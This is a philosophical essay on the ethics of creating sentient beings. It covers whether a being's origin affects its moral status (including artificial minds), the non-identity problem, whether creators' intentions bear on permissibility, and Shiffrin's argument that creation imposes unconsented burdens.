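# How a Creator's Intentions and Later Conduct Bear on the Ethics of Creating a Sentient Being

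## What exactly is judged when someone brings a mind into existence?

The ethics of creation is the part of moral philosophy concerned with whether it is right to bring a new being into existence, for what reasons, and what the creator must do afterwards. Most of the literature is about human parents, but related arguments appear in the philosophy of religion, where the creator is God, in animal ethics, where it is a breeder, and more recently in work on artificial minds. A creator here is whoever or whatever brings a being into existence, on purpose or not. The beings in question are sentient, meaning they have experiences that feel good or bad to them. A lamb has such experiences, so its life can go well or badly for it, while a rosebush has none as far as anyone knows.

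People often disagree about particular cases because they use the same words to judge different things. Someone who says "It was wrong to have that child" may be judging the decision, the parents, or how they raised the child. The remark can also easily become a judgment of the child, as if a bad beginning made the child matter less.

### Origin and moral status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. There are then reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others, regardless of the effects on anyone else. *Moral Status* holds that those reasons must rest on the being's interests. A car has no interests, so a driver's duty not to scratch his neighbour's car is a duty to the neighbour. Many philosophers think that sentience is enough for some moral status and that reasoning and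 self-awareness bring a higher one, but which attributes count, and how much, is disputed.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that neither the way a being came about nor the purpose behind it is one of those attributes. They start from the premise that anyone who grants one being more consideration than another must be able to point to a relevant difference between the two. They hold that only psychological properties (such as the ability to reason or to feel pain) and social ones (such as being someone's child or a member of a community) bear directly on status, and that a body or an origin matters only through its effect on these. In support, they observe that no influential modern secular theory lets two beings differ in status if they match in every psychological and social respect. They also imagine a society in which some members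 grew from raw materials instead of human ancestors, though neither they nor their friends know it. The paper calls it "a cruel moral mistake" to demote these members when their origin is discovered.

An Aristotelian might object that a thing has a *telos*, a defining purpose, and that a being made to fetch and carry has a different one from a human being. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that an Aristotelian has to say this, and they find the idea unattractive unless some psychological or social difference accompanies the difference in purpose. Their reply is brief and probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks in terms of natural purposes. Their own view also faces a difficulty, because if social relations can count directly, then who made a being, and for what purpose, seems to be a social fact that might count too. They allow that a being could differ from its neighbours in this one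 respect, but they hold that it would still meet any reasonable standard for full moral status if it had a human-like mind and a blameless place in society. They also think that ranking such a being lower because the law treats it as property is about as odious as doing the same to human slaves.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that two beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, even if they came into existence differently. They call this the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, where ontogeny means how a being came to exist. They support this with human cases. Few people now defend the once-common view that bloodline or caste determines a person's worth. In vitro fertilisation and the selection of sperm or eggs involve deliberate choice in making a child, but they don't lower the child's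 moral status. Even people who object to human cloning generally accept that a cloned infant would have the same status as any other infant.

Origin can still matter indirectly. If a procedure causes a fetus to develop without a brain, this affects the child's status, but only because the child then has no mind. A child in the same condition through natural causes would have the same status.

A child whose parents had it out of spite, or for a welfare payment, has the same moral status as one whose parents longed for it. But a child's full moral status doesn't show that its parents were right to have it. We also can't infer a being's status from how wrong it is for a particular person to harm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status gives the example of a parent who kills his own child. This may be worse than killing a stranger's child, yet the two children have equal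 status. The parent's relationship to his child gives him an extra reason not to kill it, which other people don't have. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that makers of artificial minds may likewise have duties to their own creation that they don't have to an identical mind made by someone else.

### The act, the parents and the upbringing

Suppose a couple who keep a hill farm have a daughter because they want someone to take it over. Asthma runs in the father's family, and they know that any child of theirs will probably have it. They want an heir mostly because they love the place, and partly because they dread growing old there alone. The daughter turns out to have asthma. They look after her well, though they nag her about the farm.

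One can judge whether creating her was permissible, meaning not wrong, given what the couple knew on the day. One can also judge the couple's character, such as whether they are generous or see a child mainly as the answer to a problem of their own. A permissible act can show bad character, and we can blame a person as well as an act. A third judgment concerns how they treat her afterwards, from the inhaler to whether they let her leave for university. These three judgments can differ. Two careless people may do nothing wrong in conceiving and then become devoted parents. Nor does thinking it through beforehand guarantee that a couple will cope with the first year.

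The couple's state of mind also has parts. An intention is what someone aims at, whether as an end or as a means. The couple aim at an heir for the farm as an end, and at having a child as the means. A motive is the concern that moves someone to act, here the love of the place and the dread. The couple foresee the asthma, but they neither intend it nor are moved by it, and their plan would go better if she could breathe freely.

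John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the difference between intention and motive in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, had objected that whether it is right to save a drowning man depends on the motive. Suppose a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant rescues him only to torture him. Mill replied that this tyrant differs from a kind rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because the rescue is the first step in an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. For Mill, the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, or "what the agent wills to do". The motive, which is the feeling behind the act, doesn't affect the act's morality unless it changes what the agent does, but it greatly affects how we should judge the agent.

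For Mill, the couple's plan for the farm bears on whether they acted rightly, and their dread of loneliness bears on what sort of people they are. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because the same couple could truthfully describe either a feeling, the dread of loneliness, or an aim, "so that we shall have company when we are old."

The distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it is central to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with one bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve and another who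 attacks a military target, certain that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first bombing and allow the second.

The doctrine never excuses a harm merely because it was a side effect. The good at stake must be weighty enough, and on plausible versions the agent must look for less harmful ways of achieving it. Moral judgements can also affect whether people call a harm intentional. Joshua Knobe's research, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, found that people are more inclined to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks the farm couple selfish may well say they caused their daughter's asthma on purpose, and that description would then partly depend on the moral judgement it was supposed to support.

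### Marie's choice

With an ordinary harm, we would naturally look for the wrong in what the act did to the victim. This is surprisingly hard to do for acts of creation, and the standard illustration is a kind of case that the philosopher Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) gives a version in which a woman called Marie is taking a drug that she knows will cause a birth defect, a withered arm, in any child she conceives now. The drug will leave her body in three months, but she does not wait, and she has a daughter, Amy. Had she waited, she would have had a different daughter, Sophie, without the defect.

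Many people's first reaction is that Marie has done something wrong, and that she has wronged Amy in particular. The claim that she has wronged Amy is the harder one to defend.

The case assumes that Amy's life is worth living, meaning it has enough good in it that she has no reason to wish it had never begun. Philosophers disagree about whether any lives fall below that line and what marks them, but they often give the example of a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) considers it generally unethical to create a person whose life one expects to be below the line. Amy is well above it, because she has one bad arm but can enjoy her life.

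The case also relies on the fact that egg and sperm cells do not survive for long, and a different pair would presumably have produced a different person. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that after even a split second's delay, a different sperm cell would very probably reach the egg. In some of the cases philosophers discuss, we can say only that a delay would very probably have produced a different person, but if Marie had waited three months, there is practically no chance that she would have had Amy.

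David Boonin has put the reasoning into five premises, which *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* reproduces. His own case features a woman named Wilma, who could have a healthy child by taking a pill once a day for two months before conceiving. In the passage that the philosopher Roger Crisp quotes, she finds this a bit too inconvenient and throws the pills away. With Marie and Amy in place of Wilma and her child, the argument runs:

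1. Conceiving now does not make Amy worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
3. Conceiving now harms nobody other than Amy.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

It follows that Marie did nothing wrong. Boonin himself calls this the Implausible Conclusion. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying whom an act wrongs when the being it affects would never have existed without that act.

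Premise 1 holds because Amy's alternative was never existing, rather than a life with two good arms. Premise 2 reflects how people ordinarily think about harm. Whoever breaks my leg has harmed me because my leg would otherwise be whole. Premise 3 is a stipulation, though a fair one, since Marie wants the baby and the birth need not burden anybody else. The last two premises express the person-affecting intuition, in Parfit's phrase the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson, an early defender of it, wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The intuition has considerable appeal, partly because it explains why a couple who decide against children do no wrong to the happy children they might have had.

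The case is different if a woman is already pregnant when she takes the drug, and her child loses the use of an arm as a result. The injury is the same, but this child could have had two good arms if its mother had not taken the drug. The child therefore has a complaint, meaning a grievance that it could itself justly hold against the person who made it. It is hard to see what complaint Amy could have against Marie, because the only way to avoid the withered arm was not to create Amy. David Wasserman, who has written on the ethics of having children with disabilities, observes that a flaw of this sort may seem a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life that the child could not have without it.

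Amy's complaint fails because she would not exist without the act she would be complaining about. It does not fail because she did not yet exist when Marie made her choice, since people who do not yet exist can be victims. Bostrom imagines somebody building a device now that will injure a being who begins to exist only tomorrow, and he holds that morality gives a reason against building it. If that being would have come into existence anyway, its complaint is as good as anyone's.

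The puzzle does not depend on Sophie either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on procreation also describes Sri, who knows that any child she conceives will have a serious cognitive disability because of a genetic condition. She has a son, Aarav, whose life is also worth living. Unlike Marie, Sri could not have had a healthier child by waiting, so a critic cannot even point to another child who would have fared better in Aarav's place.

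Some philosophers deny that Marie or Sri does anything wrong, and some find the suggestion abhorrent because of what it implies about people with disabilities. That is a reason not to rely too much on Marie's case alone, but the same problem arises in cases that don't involve disability. In another of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and after that the quality of life is much lower. Conservation would have changed who had children with whom, and when, so the people who live later would almost certainly never have existed under it. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say that the depletion left them worse off. Yet it is much harder in this case to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

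If the effect on Amy does not make Marie's act wrong, anyone who still thinks it wrong needs another reason, and one possibility is Marie's state of mind. She intended to have a child and foresaw the problem with the child's arm, and her motive may have been no worse than impatience. Other creators have worse intentions. In a case of Kavka's, a couple conceives a child to sell as a slave, and the child still has a life worth living. Many philosophers have therefore turned from the outcome to the creator's reasons, attitudes and intentions.

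Marie's alternatives also matter. One traditional statement of double effect requires agents to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can. Marie could have done this by waiting three months if the good she sought was *a child*, but not if it was Amy's life, because if Marie had waited, Amy would never have existed. We can't clearly apply the ordinary rule about choosing the less harmful course until we decide which of these goods is relevant, and whether it matters to Amy at all that Sophie would have had the better life.

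Boonin's argument does not apply to what Marie does next, because once Amy exists, her identity no longer depends on her mother's choices. Suppose that when Amy is six, her mother cannot be bothered to take her to the physiotherapist, and the arm gets worse. The same girl would have been better off with the treatment. The first premise is therefore false here, and Amy has an ordinary complaint against her mother.

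## Can a bad purpose make it wrong to create a being whose life is worth living?

Marie's worst fault was impatience, and some philosophers think she did nothing wrong. Few would be so lenient with the couple in Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), who conceive a child in order to sell him. In Kazez's retelling in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the couple want a $50,000 yacht and agree to produce a child for a slaveholder, knowing that nobody can revoke the contract once they sign it. The man takes the baby and turns out to be a fairly enlightened master, so the boy grows up with a life worth living, and he would insist that it is. He would be much better off free. But without the contract the couple would have conceived at some other time, if at all, and he would never have existed.

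The reasoning that cleared Marie therefore seems to clear this couple too. Kazez grants that selling the child was wrong, but she wants to explain why they should not have created him. She wants an explanation that doesn't oblige parents to have the best-off child they can, or oblige anyone to have children at all. It also shouldn't condemn the enslaved people in America who had children before abolition, even though they too could foresee that their children would be slaves.

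Kavka himself argued that the couple misuse their power to reproduce. Kant's rule against using people merely as means protects people, and the child doesn't exist yet when the couple sign the contract. Kavka therefore extended the rule to forbid "treating rational beings or their creation as a means only" (quoted in Hurley and Weinberg 2015, *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*). The couple break this extended rule by conceiving for the money, whoever the child turns out to be. Kavka also thought it bad in itself for people to live what he called restricted lives, which fall well short in some major respect that usually makes human life valuable, even if they are worth living on the whole. He answered the objection that the boy would have agreed to the deal rather than never exist by arguing that agreement under coercion doesn't make terms fair.

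The word "only" in the rule distinguishes the two couples. The couple on the hill farm wanted an heir, but they also wanted a daughter, and they looked after her. The yacht couple want the boy only for the money they will get by selling him.

### Does an intention affect what one may do?

Kavka takes for granted that a purpose can make an act wrong. Defenders of double effect agree, which is why they condemn the bomber who aims at civilian deaths but not the one who only foresees them. To apply their doctrine to the couple, we need a bad effect that the couple intend. They intend to hand the boy over, since that is how they get paid. But they would still have their yacht if the slaveholder freed him an hour later, so they could claim that they merely foresaw his years of forced labour. Most people would dismiss this as a technicality, because giving a child to a slaveholder just is making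 him a slave. But philosophers have found it hard to say when an effect is so closely connected to someone's means that he must intend both.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "Self-Defense" (1991), rejected the approach of judging whether an act is permissible by the agent's intention. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. He needs to know about the war, the factory and the hospital, which he can't learn by examining his own intentions. A pilot who hopes to kill children is a terrible person, but on Thomson's view this doesn't settle whether he may drop the bombs.

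T. M. Scanlon took a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) and tried to explain why so many people disagree. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how other people decided, and intentions matter a great deal to the criticism. They can also help us predict what someone will do next, since a person who wants to hurt you will probably look for another chance. According to Scanlon, people notice that intentions matter in these ways and wrongly conclude that they usually determine whether an act is permissible.

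Suppose the yacht couple had asked a friend whether they might have a child. It would not be absurd for the friend to reply, "It depends what you want it for." This seems to favour Kavka over Thomson, but the friend might only be asking about the child's future. If the couple had signed the contract by mistake, believing it to be a mortgage, a sensible friend would still tell them not to conceive, even though they had no bad purpose.

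If the couple's purpose is irrelevant, as this defence of Thomson implies, the only ground left for objecting is the boy's prospect of slavery, and any objection based on that runs into the non-identity problem again. Anyone who follows Thomson must either find another explanation of why conceiving him was wrong or accept that it wasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who appeal to the agent's character, motives or intentions are often happy to give up the idea that a wrong act must be bad for someone. These philosophers don't need to show that the boy is worse off, but they still have to answer Thomson's pilot example.

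As Hurley and Weinberg point out, Scanlon allows that the meaning of an act (its significance for the agent and for others) can depend on the agent's reasons, and that this meaning sometimes affects whether the act is permissible, as with racial discrimination. An airline may turn a passenger away because the plane is full, but not because he is black, even though he misses the flight either way. Hurley and Weinberg suggest that Scanlon could say something similar about people who create a child with no regard for its interests.

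### Why a reason for having a child might matter

Lotz's *Procreative reasons-relevance* gave this debate its name. The reasons-relevance thesis is that a person's reasons for having a child can help determine whether having it is acceptable. Lecce and Magnusson, in *Do Motives Matter?*, distinguish three grounds for the thesis: prediction, justification and expression. They use "reasons", "motives" and "intentions" interchangeably, but intentions and motives can differ. In Kavka's case, the couple intend to produce a child for the slaveholder, and their motive is to buy a yacht. The intention is what most of us find shocking. We would still want to stop a couple who sold a baby to pay for a hospital wing, although their motive would be nobler.

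On the ground of prediction, the couple's reason for having the boy matters only as evidence from which we can guess how he will live. We also need a separate standard for what counts as an acceptable life for a child. Lecce and Magnusson suggest, for the sake of argument, the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The couple's plan fails that standard because the Convention requires states to prevent the sale of children.

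Lotz thinks that "we are not entitled to infer very much at all from procreative reasons". She was writing about whether people's reasons for having a child show how capable they will be as parents, but Lecce and Magnusson extend her doubt to other outcomes. They add that the reasons may change between conception and birth. A man who wanted a son to impress his friends may love the child by the time he is born. This doubt has little force against a couple with an irrevocable contract to give their son to a slaveholder, but only because the contract lets us predict what will happen to him. He would still go to the slaveholder if they both came to love him during the pregnancy.

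Appealing to prediction also doesn't by itself solve the non-identity problem. Lecce and Magnusson, following the philosopher Claudia Mills, set that problem aside by comparing procreation with adoption. In a version adapted to Kavka's case, a couple adopt an orphan in order to sell him. We object to this because of the same prediction, so our objection can hardly depend on puzzles about people who don't exist yet. This seems right as a point about our reactions, but unlike the orphan, who could have gone to a better home, Kavka's boy had no better life available to him.

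The argument from justification starts from the fact that every life brings pain and disappointment, and nobody can ask a child beforehand whether it accepts them. Lecce and Magnusson attribute to Christine Overall the view that only reasons concerning the child's own good can justify exposing it to all this, the main one being the prospect of a loving relationship with its parents. David Wasserman also holds that the child's complaint depends on its parents' reasons. On this view, the yacht couple cannot justify creating the boy by pointing out that his life is worth living, because that was no part of why they made him. Someone who sides with Thomson will ask why it had to be part of their reason. If the same life would be good enough to justify its hardships when kinder parents gave it to him, it seems odd that it would not be good enough when his parents' motive was a yacht.

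A reason may also matter because of the attitude it expresses. The idea comes from disability advocates, who have argued that technologies for preventing disability express a low opinion of disabled people's lives. One may object to such a message because it could spread and endanger others, or because it fails to respect the person it concerns. Trading a baby for a yacht expresses the view that a child is a kind of merchandise. Lotz, in *Rethinking procreation*, also explains what is wrong with such conduct by motivation rather than harm. She treats the wrong as a collective evil that leaves no individual with a grievance. This avoids the non-identity problem, but it implies that the wrong in creating the slave is not a wrong to the slave. It is also unclear what the couple express, and to whom, if they sign in secret.

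### Two changes to the story

Suppose the slaveholder dies while the woman is pregnant. The contract lapses, the boy grows up free with his parents, and they never get their yacht. Judged by what could be predicted, conceiving him was still wrong, because anyone at the time would have expected him to be enslaved. We judge drunk drivers the same way when they happen to get home safely. But someone who judges acts only by how they turn out could object only to the couple's character.

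The slaveholder's death doesn't make the couple's reason any better as a justification. If the boy finds the contract at twenty, he may well resent them, but mainly for what they were prepared to do to him, since the hardship they had least excuse for never happened. Signing the contract and conceiving expressed the same contempt whether or not the buyer lived to collect. Expression is therefore the ground for objection that this change affects least, but it is also the ground that Scanlon's distinction challenges most, because it is easy to think that the contempt bears on how we judge the couple and not on whether they were allowed to conceive.

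The other change keeps the slavery and removes the bad purpose. Kazez imagines two states. All children born in one become slaves at eighteen, and children born in the other stay free. A couple visiting the slave state want a child, have no contraception with them, and don't wait until they get home. They intend to love the child. They foresee its enslavement but don't intend it, and they will gain nothing from it. Kazez thinks they still make a mistake.

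This couple's reasons are not objectionable for what they predict, since their love predicts a happy childhood and the slavery that follows is predictable from the state's law. One can still object to the outcome, but that objection faces the non-identity problem. Their reasons don't express contempt either, though the couple do seem rather complacent about slavery. The most useful objection concerns justification. Their reasons do concern the child's good, as Overall requires, but it is doubtful that they justify a lifetime of slavery from the age of eighteen, especially when the couple would only have had to wait until the end of their trip.

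People who were themselves slaves had no free state to go home to. They could only have a child who would be enslaved or no child at all, and this seems to explain why we hesitate to blame them better than any difference in how much they loved their children. One commenter on Kazez's post suggested that in their case the wrong belongs to the slaveholding society. Kazez grew less sure as the discussion went on and wondered whether having children in slavery was understandable but not defensible.

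Kazez's own tentative proposal doesn't rely on purposes. She argues that people have a duty not to bring about bad things, that a slave's life contains many of them, and that only a substantial benefit to the slave himself could excuse causing them. A life barely worth living isn't such a benefit. The same reader objected that she was counting the bad things twice, since calling a life worth living already means that the good in it outweighs the bad. Kazez replied with the case of a mother who skips her medicine and is by turns wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children. If they end up with one more minute of fun than of misery, that hardly shows she was right to skip it. This is a good answer to the charge of double counting, but the mother could have given the same children a better childhood by taking her medicine, whereas the slave would otherwise not have existed.

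If the visiting couple act wrongly, a bad purpose can't be the only thing wrong with creating a slave. It may still make the yacht couple's act worse, or wrong in another way.

### Can creating someone wrong him without making him worse off?

Nothing so far shows that the boy has a complaint of his own, but Hurley and Weinberg think he can have one, because we often wrong people without leaving them worse off. In an example they take from James Woodward, a racist airline refuses to sell a black woman a ticket, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved her life, but the airline still wronged her. A surgeon who gives a sleeping woman a nose job without her consent also wrongs her, even if she is delighted with the result.

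Hurley and Weinberg argue that the non-identity problem looks insoluble only if you think all moral reasons concern how good an outcome is, either for someone in particular or overall. They add second-personal reasons, a term they borrow from Stephen Darwall. If you are standing on my foot, I have a claim on you to get off, beyond the fact that the world would be better with less pain in it. On this account, to wrong someone is to violate such a claim and so to treat a person as a thing. Poisoning a river can violate the claims of people born long afterwards. The violation doesn't have to be part of anyone's purpose, since treating it as an acceptable side effect also disregards the person's claims. The account could therefore condemn the visiting couple as well as the yacht couple.

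Derek Parfit anticipated an appeal to rights and replied that people in the boy's position would waive them. When a surgeon amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, we don't say that he has violated her rights, because we can assume that she would have agreed. The boy is glad to be alive, so presumably he would have agreed too. Hurley and Weinberg answer that consent matters only where an act would be wrong without it, and that agreeing to slavery in order to exist is about as valid as agreeing at gunpoint. They also say that the boy's gladness settles only whether he has benefited. Parfit himself allows that the child of a fourteen-year-old girl, who gives him a bad start in life, can be glad to exist and yet judge that she should have waited. Hurley and Weinberg see no reason why the child can't also judge that she wronged him.

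This seems a good reply to Parfit, but it leaves open which claim the couple violate by conceiving. The airline could have respected the passenger's claim by selling her a ticket. If the boy has a claim not to come into existence as a future slave, the couple could have respected it only by not conceiving him, and then he would never have existed to have it. Hurley and Weinberg themselves press a similar point against Rahul Kumar, who had written that careless parents expose their child to an avoidable risk. They object that the risk was unavoidable for that particular child. They don't set a standard of care for creating people, and they say that moral theories will differ on which acts of procreation violate a child's claims. So their argument allows for the boy to have a complaint about his creation, but doesn't quite establish that he has one.

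It is much easier to find a claim against the slavery itself, since nobody may own the boy. But a sceptic can then say that the couple's only wrong was to hand him over. The contract makes this hard to maintain, because once they have signed it, conceiving is the last thing they control, and the handover will follow even if they change their minds. Conceiving the boy is then the first step in selling him, just as the rescue was the first step in torture for Mill's tyrant. This would make the creation wrong as part of a larger plan, and it would not apply to a couple who conceived innocently and only later thought of selling. Nor does it give the boy a reason to wish they hadn't conceived him, any more than Mill's argument gives the drowning man a reason to prefer drowning.

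### The prospective parent and the good will

Chambers (2016), in *Choosing Our Children*, holds that we can wrong people by deciding things for them that we have no authority to decide. One of her examples, taken from Elizabeth Barnes, is a painless gene therapy that permanently changes an infant's sexual orientation. The child may grow up perfectly content, but the parents still had no authority to make that choice. Parents do have to make many decisions for their children, but Chambers argues that their role exists to promote the child's future autonomy, and that people who procreate in order to become parents take on the role's obligations before the child exists. Chambers (2019), in *Wronging Future Children*, concludes that prospective parents can wrong a child just by acting badly in this role, whether creating the child harms or benefits it.

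The yacht couple should be the clearest offenders, since few things take away a person's autonomy as completely as slavery. But they don't intend to act as parents, and have carefully arranged not to. If the obligations fall only on people who intend to take on that role, they bind a man who neglects the son he wanted but not a man who breeds a son for sale. Chambers can reply that other people expect procreators to act as parents, whatever the procreators intend. The couple would then owe the boy something because they created him, not because they chose to be his parents.

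Chambers moves in that direction in her later paper, *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (2025). She argues that we hold people responsible for creating a child, and that the act itself gives them special duties to their offspring. Following Kant, she holds that the morality of the choice depends on how well the procreator wills, not on how the child fares. On this view, it doesn't matter which child results, so the non-identity problem remains unsolved but loses its moral importance.

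This Kantian view gives the same verdict on the yacht couple whether the slaveholder lives or dies, because their will is the same either way. The visiting couple's case is harder to judge, because we can describe them as willing to have a child and love it, or as willing to have a child who will be a slave so as not to wait. Kantians have long disagreed about how to choose between such descriptions. The view also explains why the couple act wrongly more easily than it explains why the boy in particular can complain. If the wrong lies in their will, and any other child would have served their purpose as well, they may be at fault without having wronged him.

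Weinberg makes motive a condition of permissible procreation. In *The Risk of a Lifetime*, she describes procreation as a risk that we impose on another person for our own benefit, and argues that only the wish for a parent's relationship with the child can justify it. Jensen's review of the book quotes her Motivation Restriction, which permits procreation only from "the desire and intention to raise, love and nurture one's child". In her dissertation, *Procreative Justice* (2001), she required only that this desire be a prominent part of the motive, and explicitly allowed for couples who also want an heir. The yacht couple violate both versions, even if the slaveholder dies.

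The visiting couple satisfy the restriction, but Weinberg's second principle, Procreative Balance, also applies to them. Under this principle, creators may impose a risk on a child only if it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in return for permission to procreate on those terms. They must assume that they will exist in any case, so they cannot argue that the child's only alternative was never existing. Hardly anyone would accept certain slavery at eighteen in return for permission to conceive a child on holiday. People born into slavery might accept such a trade, because the permission would be worth far more to them. Weinberg reasons similarly about parents in poverty, and thinks it is probably permissible for them to have one or two children. Jensen objects that, for smaller dangers, the principle gives no basis for calling a 25%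 chance of inheriting a disease too high and a 5% chance acceptable.

The Motivation Restriction also seems to forbid too much. A woman who conceives a baby for her infertile sister does not intend to raise it herself, yet most people would think her generous. Weinberg does oppose sperm and egg donation, and her theory casts some doubt on adoption, because she doesn't see how anyone could transfer a responsibility to love. Jensen replies that a child needs a parent's love but doesn't obviously need it from any particular person. If he is right, the yacht couple were wrong because they meant to hand the boy to a slaveholder, not simply because they meant to hand him over. The explanation then depends at least partly on what they expected to happen to him.

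### Should the state care why people have children?

Most people who think that parents' reasons affect the morality of having a child still don't want governments to inspect those reasons. Some appeal to reproductive freedom. Others point out that parents are often confused about their own reasons, so officials could hardly understand them better. Lecce and Magnusson think that these arguments have some force but that people overstate them. Freedom to have children doesn't plausibly include freedom to act on a motive that threatens the child with injustice, and some motives are clear, as when a parent has signed a contract with a slaveholder.

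Lecce and Magnusson's own argument starts from the fact that reasonable citizens disagree about what makes life worthwhile. People have children to be close to someone of their own blood, to obey a religious command, to keep a culture alive, or because their parents want grandchildren, and each of these reasons reflects a different view of what matters in life. Lecce and Magnusson believe that a state which respects its citizens as equals must justify its laws without taking sides between such views. A public health board with too few places for fertility treatment therefore shouldn't favour a couple who want intimacy over a couple who want to continue the family line.

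This rules out justification and expression as bases for law, since people reasonably disagree about which reasons are good enough and about what an act expresses, and leaves only prediction. Lecce and Magnusson call this the Principle of (presumptive) Procreative Motivational Irrelevance. Under it, the state should not judge people's motives for having children unless acting on those motives would predictably and reliably undermine justice. In the weak version, undermining justice means violating someone's rights. The strong version, which they find attractive, also covers threats to basic liberal values, so the state might act against people who abort female fetuses because they want only a boy. Good motives don't excuse an injustice, so the visiting couple could not defend themselves in court by proving how much they loved their child.

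The principle does not protect the yacht couple either. Lecce and Magnusson write that no sane political morality would endorse having children to produce slave labour, and the state can act on the predictable violation of the boy's rights without judging the value of a yacht. It need not police conception to do this. In discussing a different case, they suggest that a government could ban the later act that violates the child's rights and announce the ban in advance, so that would-be parents drop the plan. If no court would enforce a contract to deliver a slave, the yacht couple would have little reason to conceive.

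Lecce and Magnusson acknowledge the worry that this neutrality secretly rests on a contested ideal, such as personal autonomy. They don't claim to have answered it fully, but they think their opponents have the harder task. When having a child violates nobody's rights and threatens no basic liberal value, someone who wants the law to judge parents' motives must explain why the law should force one group's beliefs about having children on people who reject them.

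## Can a good purpose justify creating a being who will bear hardship?

The good intentions of the couple visiting the slave state did little to excuse them, because they could have waited until they got home. Ordinary parents cannot spare their child hardship by waiting. They know before they conceive that any child they have will fall ill, lose people it loves and eventually die. If they owe anyone a justification, they will have to find it in some good they hope to do, for the child or for somebody else.

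### The man hit by gold

In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), Seana Shiffrin argues that creating anyone, even a healthy child in a happy home, imposes serious burdens on a person who hasn't agreed to them. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island. They are already comfortable, and he can't ask them what they want, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold. One cube hits a man and breaks his arm. The gold is worth millions, and the man admits he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him.

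Shiffrin compares the donor with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save his life. The rescuer also acts without consent, but he does so to prevent a worse harm, whereas the gold didn't save the islander from anything. Shiffrin calls goods of this kind pure benefits, and she holds that we may not seriously injure people without their consent merely to give them such benefits.

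On her account, parents are more like the donor than the rescuer. Nobody suffers by never existing, so creating a child can't rescue it from anything, and whatever is good in its life is a pure benefit that comes with hardships. She also doubts that parents may assume the child would have agreed. When doctors assume this about an unconscious patient, something terrible will happen if they do nothing, and they may know something of what the patient values. But nobody is worse off if parents don't have a child, and they can't know the child's values in advance. The hardships may also turn out to be severe, and a person who later decides she would rather have declined life has no easy way out of it.

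Shiffrin can hold all this without claiming that the child would have been better off never existing, because she rejects the premise about harm used to defend Marie. She thinks an illness or a broken arm is a harm because of the condition the person is in, whatever the alternative was.

Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that Shiffrin's argument supports anti-natalism, the view that it is almost always wrong to bring people into existence, and considers this case no less compelling than David Benatar's more famous one. Shiffrin herself appears unwilling to go that far, but she does want creators to stop treating procreation as innocent by default. In her view, they need a reason weighty enough for the burdens they impose, and even with a good reason they may be answerable for some of those burdens.

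### Do the goods of a life justify its burdens?

Christopher Belshaw argues that it is wrong to create people even if their lives would contain enough good to be worth living. He thinks there is always a reason to prevent suffering, but that pleasures and other goods count for nothing against it unless the being already desires them. A baby has no desires about its future, so on his view its future pleasures can't make up for its pains. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, replies that Belshaw gives no argument for treating goods and evils so unequally. People sensibly accept a debilitating operation in order to live longer and enjoy more. If goods can outweigh evils in that choice, it is unclear why they should count for nothing when we decide whether to create somebody.

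McMahan thinks the reason to create a happy being is weaker than the reason not to create an equally unhappy one. He also doubts that every later good can compensate a baby for pain. On his view, an individual's interest in its future depends on psychological links such as memory and continuing desires, and these hardly exist between a baby and the thirty-year-old it will become. A happy marriage at thirty therefore can't compensate the baby for its pain now, but comfort an hour before or after the pain can, and babies normally get enough of it. He concludes that procreation is generally permissible.

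Shiffrin could accept most of this, since she doesn't deny that the gold outweighs the broken arm. She objects that the donor made the trade on the islander's behalf, whereas a patient who accepts an operation makes it for himself. To answer her, we need cases in which someone may impose a serious burden on another person purely for that person's benefit. The example of upbringing supports Shiffrin about as much as it supports her critics. We accept that parents may make a reluctant child practise the violin, but not that they may break her arm to make her a better violinist.

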